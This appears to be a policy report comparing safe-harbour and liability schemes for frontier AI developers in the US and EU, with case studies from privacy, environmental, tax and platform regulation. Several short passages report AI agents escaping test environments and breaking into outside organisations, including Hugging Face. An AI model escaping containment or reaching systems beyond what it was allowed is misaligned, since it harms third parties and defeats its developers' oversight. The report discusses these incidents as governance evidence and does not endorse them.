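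A developer can tell from its training plan and accounts whether it is covered, without knowing how its model compares with others. Suppose a company had revenue of $400 million in 2026 and starts a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations in 2027. Under SB 53, it has lighter duties than a large developer throughout 2027. If its revenue reaches $600 million that year, it becomes a large developer in January 2028, with months of warning.

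Like the EU's compute presumption, these thresholds can miss models that are highly capable for their compute. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that statutes cover large AI developers instead of particular models. The revenue test in the state laws partly does this. A test based only on the company would make planning even easier for developers, because upgrading a model could not change their status.

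The compliance question is also fairly easy to answer under SB 53, largely because the law leaves so much to the developer. Each large developer sets out its own capability thresholds and safeguards in a framework that it must then follow, so a developer that promises less has fewer commitments it could breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the state laws do not guarantee that a framework is adequate. The criticism is fair, but the lack of such a guarantee is also why these laws hardly need a safe harbour. If a state began to judge whether frameworks were adequate, it would create the same uncertainty that Article 55 creates in the EU.

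SB 53 lets developers meet its incident-reporting duty, but no other, by following a federal standard. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own reporting rules. A developer that declares its intention to follow the designated document counts as complying with the state duty as long as it meets the federal standard, and breaches the California law if it does not. A developer's framework must also describe how the developer takes account of national and international standards, but following them creates no presumption that the framework is sound.

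A designation in California has no effect in New York or Illinois, so a developer has to check each state's law for an equivalent clause. California may also have little to designate. Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026) reports that the White House's 2026 framework for frontier models has no process for companies to report real-world incidents publicly. The public also cannot read the framework, so California could hardly base a public duty on it.

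In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and co-authors (2026) expect how California applies its law to affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. That seems likely, because a company that has written a framework for California will want to reuse it elsewhere.

### Defences in Texas and Colorado

The prohibitions in Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act depend on harmful intent, not on what a model can do. The Act gives companies that follow NIST's risk framework a defence only if they discovered the violation themselves, through an internal review, while substantially complying with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. A company can also use the defence if it found the violation through outside feedback or adversarial testing. Following the framework therefore doesn't protect a company if the attorney general finds the violation first.

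The attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. This helps frontier developers only slightly, because few of them intend the harms that the law forbids.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act offered something closer to the EU's presumption of conformity. It required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by systems that make important decisions, such as those about jobs or loans. If a company met the Act's specific requirements, such as documentation, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise. But legislators postponed the Act from February to June 2026, and then appear to have replaced it before it took effect with a narrower law based on notices and explanations. The new law apparently dropped both the duty of care and the presumption, so a company that had spent two years preparing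 to qualify would have lost the legal benefit.

### Certification in exchange for a liability shield

The most detailed American proposal for a safe harbour comes from Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Dean Ball wrote it before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It would work as follows:

1. A legislature sets up a commission of officials and outside experts, which licenses private bodies to write safety and security standards. The bodies must be technically competent and independent of the industry.
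2. A developer chooses one of these bodies and applies for certification. Nobody has to take part.
3. The body checks the developer against its standards and audits it once a year.
4. While it is certified, the developer is immune from tort claims (claims for compensation for wrongful harm) over other people's misuse of its models.
5. The body can withdraw the certificate from a developer that stops complying. The commission audits the bodies in turn and can revoke their licences if they are negligent.

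The shield does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also does not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, or duties under other statutes, such as consumer protection and civil rights laws. Ball also suggests weaker versions. In one, the shield covers only incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that, the developer would have either no protection or a presumption of reasonable care that the victim could rebut. In another, the presumption replaces the shield and applies to all tort claims.

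| Event (invented) | Full shield | Shield up to $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| A customer uses the model for a fraud that costs victims $20 million | Developer protected | Developer protected |
| A customer's cyberattack does $800 million of damage to property | Developer protected | No protection, or only a presumption of reasonable care |
| The developer's own agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company | Not protected | Not protected |
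| A customer exploits a flaw that the developer recklessly ignored | Not protected | Not protected |
| A state sues the developer under its consumer protection law | Not protected | Not protected |

The third row resembles OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents of its own (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Ball's shield would probably not have helped either company, since no customer had misused the models.

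California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers. A certified developer would have had a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The bill did not pass that year. Supporters have since promoted similar bodies under the name "independent verification organisations", and several 2026 proposals use them without protecting developers from liability.

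### Is the shield worth its price?

Ball first argues for the shield on the ground that lawsuits are unpredictable. Most tort cases are dismissed or settled, so they produce few precedents, and juries award very different sums for similar harms. If courts governed frontier AI, judges and juries with no special knowledge would set the first real safety standards, in whatever cases happened to reach them. Ball recalls the American insurance crisis of the 1980s, when uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care centres and even town governments unable to afford insurance, or to get it at all. Unlike a verdict, a certifier's standards would be available to a developer before a training run.

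He also expects private bodies to write and revise standards faster than a government agency could. They could introduce a new standard without new legislation, and use AI to generate evaluations and monitor compliance. Different bodies could specialise, for example in open models or robotics.

Ball's other main argument is that providers of basic technologies are not normally liable for what their customers do. The victims of a telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company. But the comparison is weaker than he suggests, because a telephone company has little control over what its customers talk about, while an AI developer can train its model to refuse some requests and can monitor for others. Ball himself says that only the developer can take primary responsibility for making a model resist "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round its safeguards) and for monitoring illicit requests. If the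 developer neglects these tasks, holding it partly responsible for the misuse doesn't seem strange.

Critics worry that certifiers will compete by being lenient, since developers choose and pay them. Ball answers that all of a certifier's clients lose their protection if it loses its licence. Suppose companies A and B both choose the most lenient certifier, and B's poorly supervised model causes a disaster. The commission revokes the certifier's licence, and A loses its protection too. This risk gives A a reason to choose a stricter certifier.

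This threat would probably work against a small, careless certifier, but it looks less convincing against a large one. If a single body had certified most of the leading developers, revoking its licence would immediately expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits, so the commission might well hesitate. The threat also undermines the certainty the scheme is meant to provide, because a careful company could lose its protection through a competitor's fault. Ball does not explain whether that company could then be sued over misuse that had already happened. A transition period of, say, six months for developers that had done nothing wrong would reduce the problem but weaken the deterrent somewhat.

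ARI's blueprint deals with leniency more directly. The government would conduct all examinations at first. Accredited private verifiers would join only where officials had certified that enough qualified ones existed. At the last stage, each developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign a second. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Officials would investigate any marked difference between the two examinations, so a lenient verifier would risk being caught unless the second was lenient too.

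The objection about victims is harder to answer. Someone who loses their savings to a fraudster can still sue the fraudster, but the fraudster may be anonymous, abroad or bankrupt. Limiting the shield to misuse doesn't help this person, because misuse is what harmed them. Ball replies that lawsuits already compensate people badly, because only about half of the money reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for people injured by vaccines. But that programme pays them from a fund, and his proposal doesn't include one. A levy on certified developers could pay for a fund, and it would cost each developer a predictable amount.

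Of Ball's versions, the capped shield seems best suited to frontier models because it makes ordinary claims predictable and leaves developers with a strong financial reason to prevent a catastrophe. It also fits Schwartzstein and Shleifer's finding that compliance should bring only partial protection where a regulator may mistakenly approve dangerous activities.

### Rewards for finding and fixing one's own mistakes

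Some American laws and proposals protect companies that discover a violation themselves. Colorado's 2024 Act included a defence much like Texas's for a company that found and corrected a violation while following a recognised risk framework. ARI's blueprint would protect a developer that finds and corrects errors in its filings in good faith, and would never punish a developer merely for a truthful disclosure.

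The size of the reward for confessing matters. Suppose a developer realises that it failed to report an incident, and that the state has a one-in-five chance of finding out. The fine would be $1 million, the maximum for a violation of SB 53. If the developer stays silent, it expects to pay $200,000. Confessing saves it money only if doing so reduces the fine to less than that, a discount of more than 80%. A discount of a third or a half would be too small. Better detection would lower the discount needed, to a little over 50% if the state found half of all violations.

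In Texas, the correction period starts only when the attorney general writes to a company, which gives companies little reason to look for problems beforehand. It would be better to reserve most of the leniency for companies that report problems before hearing from the attorney general, and to give none to those that acted recklessly or keep repeating the same violation.

None of this removes the risk of a lawsuit. A report to the state may help a victim prove that the developer knew about a flaw, so a developer might keep quiet even if the state had promised not to fine it. ARI's protection is narrower still, as it covers correcting an error in a filing, which is much easier than admitting that a safeguard never worked.

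### Federal review before release

The federal government began setting up a review of frontier models in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for testing models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Unlike the state laws, the order is therefore capability-triggered, but participation is voluntary.

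Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. The developer can also give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

The first of these is the nearest American equivalent to an advance ruling on coverage, but the order sets no deadline for an answer and states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. A developer told in March that its model is not covered would therefore have no remedy if officials changed their minds in May. The 30-day limit applies only to the government's access before the first partners receive the model. The order does not fix how long the partner stage lasts, so a developer cannot use it to work out a public release date.

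Officials gave companies the framework's details in August, but only orally and in a document that stayed in the room. Attendees could not scan or photograph it, according to Axios, so companies have had to rely largely on memory. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August gave the fullest account, based on several people briefed on the meetings. The framework exempts open models and defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. Various officials conduct the review rather than a single office.

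The exemption gives certainty to developers of open models, but it is hard to defend on safety grounds, since nobody can recall an open model after release. A company might even publish a model's parameters to avoid the review.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that companies with closed models want to know early whether the framework will cover what they are building. However, the threshold is classified, and officials share it only "as appropriate". Officials have also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that are close to release instead of early versions. That makes the tests more accurate, but the developer gets its answer only after spending most of its money. Smaller companies have the least information. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that they were unhappy about being left out, and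 Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) described fears that companies which had not been briefed would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about.

A reasonable argument for keeping the tests secret is that developers could otherwise game them and attackers could learn what the government worries about, but this doesn't justify hiding the procedure, the deadlines or the general level of capability that brings a model under review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It recommends that federally funded research centres with cybersecurity experience act as independent assessors and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Officials with security clearances would still make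 the final decision. These changes would add a step, but developers could expect more consistent results.

### Is the government really holding models back?

ARI's blueprint states that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The part about unspecified criteria is largely correct, in that criteria may well exist but most developers cannot read them. The order makes the tests classified, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what developers did not yet know.

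"Regularly preventing" goes further than the public record, which consists of a handful of quite different cases:

- **Anthropic, June.** The government put the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which effectively took them off the market, Forlini reports. It then worked with the company on security before they became available again.
- **OpenAI, June and July.** OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, as AP (2026) reported on 26 June. The public release followed on 9 July.
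- **Google, July.** Google said that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. No reported delay resulted.
- **OpenAI, August.** OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's own safety framework required this and that it informed the government voluntarily.

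Only the first case clearly involved legal compulsion, and it concerned models that customers could already use. The second was a delay of about two weeks in public access, after a request. The government has therefore restricted or delayed some releases, at least once by legal compulsion, without publishing its criteria. There may be other cases that neither side has disclosed.

A request can still be hard to refuse. Executive Order 14409 says its provisions cannot be used to create a mandatory licence, but the measures against Anthropic rested on a separate power, export controls. OpenAI received its request about two weeks after the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, its main rival. However, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a source who says OpenAI was already working with the administration before then. Sam Altman, OpenAI's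 chief executive, accepted extensive testing but objected to the government "picking the customers", according to teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6 as US seeks early access*.

Conner describes the result as a de facto licensing system, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. This seems about right in practice for the leading closed models. Legally, developers are worse off than they would be under a real licence. A licensing statute would normally set out what they must prove and give them a decision they could rely on or challenge in court. A developer that cooperates fully now gets goodwill, but the government could still impose export controls the following week.

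### The 2026 federal blueprints

Several organisations have proposed statutes to give this a firmer legal basis. OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June 2026, and Khan (2026) analyses it clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Under the blueprint, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models before public release. Developers would have to take part, but CAISI could only recommend safeguards. The developer would make the final decision and publish the findings along with its response. Congress would set a deadline, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff, equipment or time, the developer could release the model without penalty.

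Developers would get a date they could plan around, which neither the EU nor the current American review gives them. Khan objects that the rule constrains developers least when CAISI is busiest. Suppose CAISI can complete 12 evaluations a year and five developers release four covered models each. Eight of the 20 models would go out unevaluated, and a developer might gain by releasing at the busiest time. If every model had to wait for its evaluation, the queue would grow by eight models a year. Khan suggests a time-limited extension when CAISI misses the deadline, or funding to match the workload. An extension of, say, 30 days that CAISI could use once per model would keep the date predictable and might be enough for a temporary rush, but it would not make up for a permanent shortage of staff.

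Anthropic published a different plan eight days later. Khan compares the plan's testing regime to the Federal Aviation Administration's because the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. A developer would face a greater risk of being refused release, but customers, and perhaps a court, might give more weight to a pass.

ARI would have a federal regulator set minimum standards for every covered developer's safety framework. A developer would be covered if it had trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Developers could predict whether they were covered about as easily as under SB 53. In an emergency, senior officials could immediately halt a model's development or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would then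 stay in force while the court considered the request, but only for a fixed period. To grant the extension, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

| Scheme | Who checks the model | Power to stop a release | Deadline | Protection from liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA and other agencies | None under the order itself | Up to 30 days of access; none for a decision | None |
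| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | None | Set by Congress; release allowed if CAISI misses it | No "blanket" safe harbour |
| ARI's blueprint | Government examiners, perhaps with private verifiers later | Emergency orders | 72 hours, unless the government goes to court | No immunity, safe harbour or presumption |

Neither blueprint offers developers the kind of shield Ball proposed in 2025, which is surprising in the case of OpenAI, which would benefit from one. OpenAI's blueprint bans "blanket" safe harbours, but that could still allow a narrow one, and Khan notes that it is unclear whether compliance would protect a developer or merely count as evidence of due care. ARI's blueprint is much clearer that a developer could pass every examination and still lose a lawsuit. ARI would also withhold liability protection from private verifiers once the government relied mainly on their work.

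The blueprints also differ on state law. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same frontier risks. ARI would let a developer satisfy a state duty by meeting a federal one that covers the same conduct and is at least as protective. States could still demand more. OpenAI's approach would give developers a single set of rules, but Khan warns that if Congress removed the state laws before CAISI had working evaluation methods, there would be a period with neither. Developers might welcome that at first, but they would be planning training runs for a federal regime whose tests did not exist yet.

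The administration also wants one national standard. According to a Hoover Institution paper, an executive order of December 2025 sought to preempt state AI laws, and a legislative framework of March 2026 urged Congress to pass a uniform rule. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remains law for now. A company planning a model for 2028 can be fairly sure what California, New York and Illinois require today, but much less sure that those laws will still apply when it releases the model.

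## Did earlier safe harbours weaken enforcement in other fields?

Lawmakers have little experience of safe harbours for frontier AI, but regulators of privacy, pollution, tax and online platforms have used similar arrangements for years, with widely varying results. American environmental inspectors seem to have eased scrutiny of companies that mostly deserved the leniency. An EU-US data protection scheme ran for about nine years without any enforcement action, while many of its members ignored its simplest requirements.

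### What counts as weaker enforcement?

A safe harbour can weaken enforcement in measurable ways. Regulators may inspect protected firms less often, or impose fewer or smaller penalties on them for the same violations. Protected firms may also behave worse than they would have without the protection. Of these effects, only worse conduct necessarily harms the public. For example, a regulator that moves inspections from careful firms to careless ones reduces enforcement for some firms but may well improve it overall.

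Simply comparing members of a safe harbour with outsiders can mislead, because better firms may be more likely to join. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of 60 careful companies and 30% of 40 careless ones break a rule each year, and that 50 of the careful companies and 10 of the careless ones join a new safe harbour. If nobody's conduct changes, about 9% of members break the rule each year, compared with about 24% of outsiders, so the harbour looks successful even though it has had no effect. Even if joining made every member 50% more likely to break the rule, the members' rate would be only about 14%, and they would still look better than outsiders. The bias can also run the other way, since some companies seek protection because they expect trouble.

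The number of violations in official records also depends on how often inspectors visit. If they visit members half as often, they will find roughly half as many violations even if members behave as before.

It is fairer to follow the same companies before and after they join, and to compare the change with that at similar companies that did not join. Of the cases below, only the environmental one has a study of this kind. The evidence for the others is mostly audits, enforcement records and court judgments, which can show that protected companies broke the rules but not whether they would have behaved better without the protection.

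### Unchecked self-certification: the EU-US Safe Harbor

From 1995, EU law allowed companies to send personal data only to countries that protected it adequately, and the United States as a whole did not qualify. In July 2000 the Commission decided that American companies would qualify if they signed up to privacy principles issued by the US Department of Commerce. A company joined by publishing a privacy policy that followed the principles and declaring to the Department every year that it complied. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, could then treat a broken promise as deception.

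*The US Safe Harbor* (Connolly 2008) reports that the consultancy Galexia checked all 1,597 entries on the Department's list and found only 1,109 current members. Galexia tested these members against only one of the seven principles, on enforcement and dispute resolution, and 348 met its most basic requirements. Some companies had no accessible privacy policy. Others sent complainants to arbitrators who charged up to $1,200 an hour, which few people would pay to pursue a complaint about a misused email address. A further 206 companies falsely claimed on their websites to be members, and private "trustmark" schemes vouched for 36 of them.

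Galexia read documents and did not examine how companies handled data. A company with a two-sentence privacy policy might still have protected its customers' information. The study therefore shows that membership was poor evidence of compliance, but it does not show how many people were harmed.

For most of the scheme's life, companies had little reason to fear FTC action. The FTC received no complaints in the scheme's first ten years, according to the European Commission's review *on the Functioning of the Safe Harbour* (2013), and brought its first cases only in 2009. The Department had removed 323 companies from its list by the end of 2011, but apparently none because its own checks had found a compliance problem. European data protection authorities could suspend transfers to a company, but seem never to have done so. In the scheme's defence, the Future of Privacy Forum (2013), a think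 tank, reported that company executives it interviewed took the threat of FTC action seriously.

The Department's early checks seem to have missed many problems. In 2010 it asked 18% of first-time applicants to improve their applications or privacy policies. In the first nine months of 2013, after pressure from the European Commission, it asked 56% to do so. The increase probably reflects stricter checks rather than worse applications.

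False claims of membership are harder to interpret. Connolly (2013), in *EU/US Safe Harbor*, told the European Parliament that the number of false claims had risen to 427 and that FTC action had made little difference. But membership nearly tripled over the same period, so false claims fell from about 19 to 13 per 100 current members. That rate is still high, given that anyone could check a claim against a public list.

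The FTC became much more active after Connolly filed complaints with it in early 2013 and the European Commission criticised the scheme that November. In June 2014 the FTC (2014) approved final orders against 14 companies, including American Apparel and BitTorrent. IAPP's *Will the FTC’s Recent Safe Harbor Settlements Quench Europe’s Thirst* reported that an FTC commissioner denied that European pressure had prompted the enforcement. Thirteen more settlements followed in August 2015, none of which included a fine, according to *Caveat Vendor* by the law firm Paul Hastings.

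The FTC's chairwoman told the European Commission in February 2016 that the agency had brought 39 Safe Harbor cases (Ramirez, 2016). Only three, against Google, Facebook and Myspace, alleged breaches of the privacy principles themselves, and all three were among the first ten cases. The next 29 all concerned false claims of certification. An official could find a false claim by checking a company's website against the Department's list, but finding out whether a company used data as it had promised required an investigation.

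On the evidence, this scheme hid violations. The Department and the FTC had hardly looked at any of the companies, so they had no basis for deciding which ones they could trust with less scrutiny.

The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the scheme in *Schrems* (2015) that October, mainly because American authorities did not have to follow its principles, which gave way to national security. On enforcement, a lesser concern, the judgment accepted self-certification in principle but stressed that its reliability depends on effective ways to detect and punish violations. The Court gave companies no transition period, so even those that had complied fully lost their legal basis for transfers at once. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) reports that the Court struck down a second scheme in 2020. A third survived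 its first court test in September 2025, and its challenger appealed the following month.

### A certifier paid by its clients: children's privacy

The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires websites and online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. A company can join a private programme that the FTC has approved as a safe harbour. In most circumstances, it faces the programme's own review and discipline procedures instead of a formal FTC investigation. The programme must review each member's practices at least once a year and have effective ways to discipline those that break its rules, according to the law firm Mintz's *FTC Approves Another COPPA Safe Harbor Program* (2014).

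In theory this is much stronger than self-certification, because someone outside the company looks at what it does. But members choose and pay the programme, so it has the same reason to be lenient as the private certifiers in Ball's proposal for frontier AI.

The FTC approved one such programme, run by Aristotle International, in 2012. In 2021 its staff warned Aristotle that they had concerns about its monitoring and might withdraw the approval. Aristotle said on 1 June that it was leaving the scheme, and on 4 August the FTC announced that it had removed Aristotle from the list. The FTC added that companies which had paid Aristotle to take part could no longer receive favourable treatment. A senior official also pointed to a conflict of interest in the way such programmes are funded (Millar and Marshall, 2021).

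The FTC had therefore used its strongest sanction on a certifier that was already leaving. The removal was the first since enforcement of the law began two decades earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Aristotle Loses FTC Approval for Children’s Privacy Compliance* (2021). One removal in twenty years could mean that the certifiers were good or that the FTC seldom checked them.

The history of TRUSTe, another approved certifier, suggests that the FTC checked certifiers too little. In 2014 the FTC alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews of companies displaying its privacy seals, while telling the public it reviewed them every year. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case and kept its approval under the children's privacy law. Three years later it paid New York State another $100,000 over its assessments of popular children's websites.

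No evidence here compares how certified and uncertified companies treat children's data, so the effect of certification on members' conduct remains unknown. Delegating routine reviews was sensible because the FTC had too few staff to visit every children's website each year. But delegation depended on the FTC watching a handful of certifiers closely, and for long periods it apparently did not. Since 2025, FTC rules have required certifiers to publish their member lists and report more to the agency, which should make neglect easier to spot.

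### Inspectors moved elsewhere: the environmental audit policy

The best evidence comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under its 1995 Audit Policy, a company that finds a violation through its own checks can have the penalty reduced or waived. It must generally report the violation within 21 days, correct it within 60 days and take steps to prevent another. Repeated violations and those that caused serious harm are excluded. Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003.

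The EPA did not promise these facilities fewer inspections. Some of its staff saw a company's admission of a violation as a sign of good faith, while others suspected the company was hiding more.

In a 2008 working paper, Toffel and Short matched 688 facilities that had reported violations with others in the same industry that had not. Matched facilities had the same enforcement record and the same number of air pollution inspections and violations in each of the previous two years. The researchers then compared how the two groups changed over the following years. They measured conduct by counting "one-time" releases of toxic chemicals, which come from events outside normal production, such as a ruptured tank. This is a better measure than recorded violations because these releases can happen whether or not an inspection is due.

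| Facilities that reported violations | Change in one-time toxic releases | Change in inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% fewer | 17% fewer |
| Clean record in the reporting year and the two years before | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
| At least one citation in that period | No clear change | No clear change |

All changes are relative to matched facilities that did not report. The average facility had 1.7 such releases a year beforehand, so the overall fall was about one release per facility every three years. Inspectors visited facilities with clean records less often, and those facilities improved. Inspectors kept visiting facilities with poor records, which did not clearly improve. The published version of the study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), also concludes that the lighter scrutiny was warranted.

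Inspections fell here, so enforcement weakened by the simplest test, but conduct improved. This is the clearest case in which lighter inspection was a sensible use of resources, especially since about half of American states told the EPA that they could not afford the inspections they had committed to.

The design deals with much of the selection problem but not all of it. A facility might have started both reporting violations and maintaining its tanks because it hired a more careful manager, in which case the policy would explain little of the improvement. Facilities also report their own toxic releases, and one that expects fewer inspections could report them less thoroughly. But better internal checks could lead a facility to notice and report releases it used to miss, which would make the true improvement larger than the measured one. The difference in releases between facilities with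 clean and poor records was only marginally statistically significant.

The policy probably also depended on inspectors. An earlier version, *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007), cites research which found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations after a recent inspection or prosecution, or when the EPA had singled them out for attention, although the evidence on this point is mixed. It also cites work suggesting that companies did not disclose their most significant violations. A regulator that relied on self-reporting alone might therefore learn mainly about minor violations, such as late paperwork.

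### Secret rulings: Apple in Ireland

Tax rulings bind the authority that gives them, and until recently other authorities in the EU often did not know what was in those rulings. This mattered because a government can use a generous ruling to attract a company at other countries' expense. Under EU law, a ruling that treats one company more favourably than the normal tax rules allow can be illegal state aid, and the European Commission can order the government to recover the aid.

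In tax rulings issued in 1991 and 2007, Ireland allowed two Irish-registered Apple companies to attribute most of their profits to "head offices" that, according to the Commission, had no employees or premises. No country taxed those profits at the time. The Commission calculated that one of the companies paid an effective tax rate of 0.005% in 2014, or €50 per €1 million of profit.

The Commission began asking questions in 2013, shortly after a US Senate hearing on Apple's taxes, and in 2016 it ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion plus interest from Apple. Ireland and Apple challenged the decision. The EU's General Court annulled it in 2020, but on 10 September 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and upheld the Commission's order.

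The rulings had by then shielded Apple for most of three decades. The Irish authority had no reason to challenge a method it had approved, and nobody else could easily see that method. The Commission can go back only ten years from its first inquiry, so it could not recover the benefits from the 1990s. Apple also paid no fine, because recovery of state aid only takes back the unlawful benefit with interest, which is a weak deterrent if the chance of discovery is small.

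Most tax rulings probably do no more than settle a difficult question early, and Apple's case does not show that they usually hide violations. The Commission chose which rulings to pursue, and it still lost in court over Luxembourg's rulings for Fiat, Amazon and Engie and the Netherlands' ruling for Starbucks.

Secrecy was the worst feature of advance tax rulings, and governments have partly removed it. In 2014 journalists published hundreds of leaked Luxembourg tax rulings for multinational companies. Since 2017 EU tax authorities have automatically exchanged information about cross-border rulings, but the public and competitors still cannot normally read the rulings.

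### Free exit: the disinformation code

The EU's disinformation code began in 2018 as a voluntary text, with Facebook, Google and Twitter among the first to sign. A stronger version followed in June 2022, with 44 commitments on subjects such as political advertising, fact-checking and data access for researchers. The code could not have weakened enforcement much before August 2023, when the Digital Services Act (DSA) began to apply to the largest platforms, because until then the Commission had little EU law on disinformation to enforce.

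Twitter left the code in May 2023, three months before those duties began, and paid no penalty for leaving. But that December the Commission opened formal proceedings against the company, now called X, and two years later it fined X €120 million for misleading "verified" badges, a poor public archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The code had also covered advertising archives and research access, but these had become legal duties, so leaving the code did not help X avoid them.

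A company gained more by leaving a code when the law behind it was vague. In February 2025 the Commission recognised the disinformation code as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA). From July, the annual independent audits that the DSA requires of very large platforms would also cover the commitments they had signed under the code. A month before the recognition, Google told the Commission that it would drop its fact-checking commitments and would not build fact checks into its search results or YouTube. The DSA requires very large platforms to reduce serious risks to public debate, but it does not require them to use fact-checkers.

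Google had never favoured the idea, and American politics had just turned against fact-checking, so the coming audits may not have been the main reason. Still, the timing fits a problem with any voluntary code, which is that companies have more reason to commit to less when regulators attach more consequences to their commitments. The code could then become much weaker while an official who checks only the remaining commitments still reports excellent compliance.

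### Which of these mechanisms carry over to AI?

False claims of membership are unlikely to trouble the AI Office, because the list of signatories is short and a false claim by a leading developer would be obvious within days. But the temptation to enforce whatever is easiest to check does carry over from earlier schemes. An official can see at once whether a Model Report arrived on time, but needs much more skill to judge whether the evaluators tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous capability. The AI Office is better placed than the Department of Commerce was, because signatories have to send it their evaluation results and samples of the model's outputs, though someone still has to read them critically.

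The problem of the paid certifier applies most directly to American proposals such as Ball's liability shield. There are only a few frontier developers to certify, so losing one client could cost a certifier a large part of its income, whereas a children's privacy programme could afford to lose a small website. The risk is smaller in the EU, because outside evaluators supply evidence and the Commission decides whether a developer complies. But developers generally choose and pay the evaluators, and an evaluator that hopes to test a developer's next model may hesitate to call the current one dangerous.

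The environmental results are the most encouraging but the hardest to apply to AI. Inspectors responsible for thousands of facilities save a great deal of work by skipping the reliable ones, but the AI Office supervises only a handful of frontier developers and would save little by skipping any of them. A clean record is also less informative in AI, because a new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, while a chemical plant runs much the same equipment from year to year. If an inspector wrongly trusts a plant, the result is usually a local spill, whereas a frontier model with inadequate safeguards could do harm in many countries at once. The incentive to confess should apply better to AI, at least for minor violations, if developers believe that officials might otherwise find out.

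Apple's tax rulings depended on governments competing for a company's business. Such competition is mostly absent under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, because the Commission alone enforces them and collects no corporate tax from developers. It may still feel pressure to be lenient with European companies that are trying to catch up. The problem of secrecy applies more clearly. If the Commission accepts a developer's argument that its model is outside the systemic-risk tier without publishing the decision, competitors and independent researchers will find it hard to point out a mistake.

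A developer can leave the Code of Practice as freely as Twitter left the disinformation code, but it would gain less because Article 55 would still apply. A more realistic risk is that a developer stays in and cuts its commitments. Signatories write their own risk tiers, so a developer whose new model is about to reach one could raise that tier's threshold and remain a signatory in good standing. The AI Office could object, but outsiders might never notice the change.

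## Has the Code of Practice softened EU enforcement so far?

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. In the four months since, it has questioned more than 30 developers, but it has not publicly ordered any of them to change or withdraw a model, and it has announced no fines. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that seem closest to a formal investigation, have both signed the whole Code. This is some evidence against the worry that signing protects a company from enforcement, but there are too few cases to settle the question.

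### From cooperation to formal questions

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the AI Office's approach as very cooperative in the year before these powers began. He saw this at first hand, because his firm represents developers of general-purpose models. That year is poor evidence about the Code's effect, since the Commission could not yet fine signatories or non-signatories.

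In July 2026, just before the Commission's enforcement powers began, two companies disclosed incidents that it could investigate. OpenAI said its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic said its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. The Commission was talking to both companies by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

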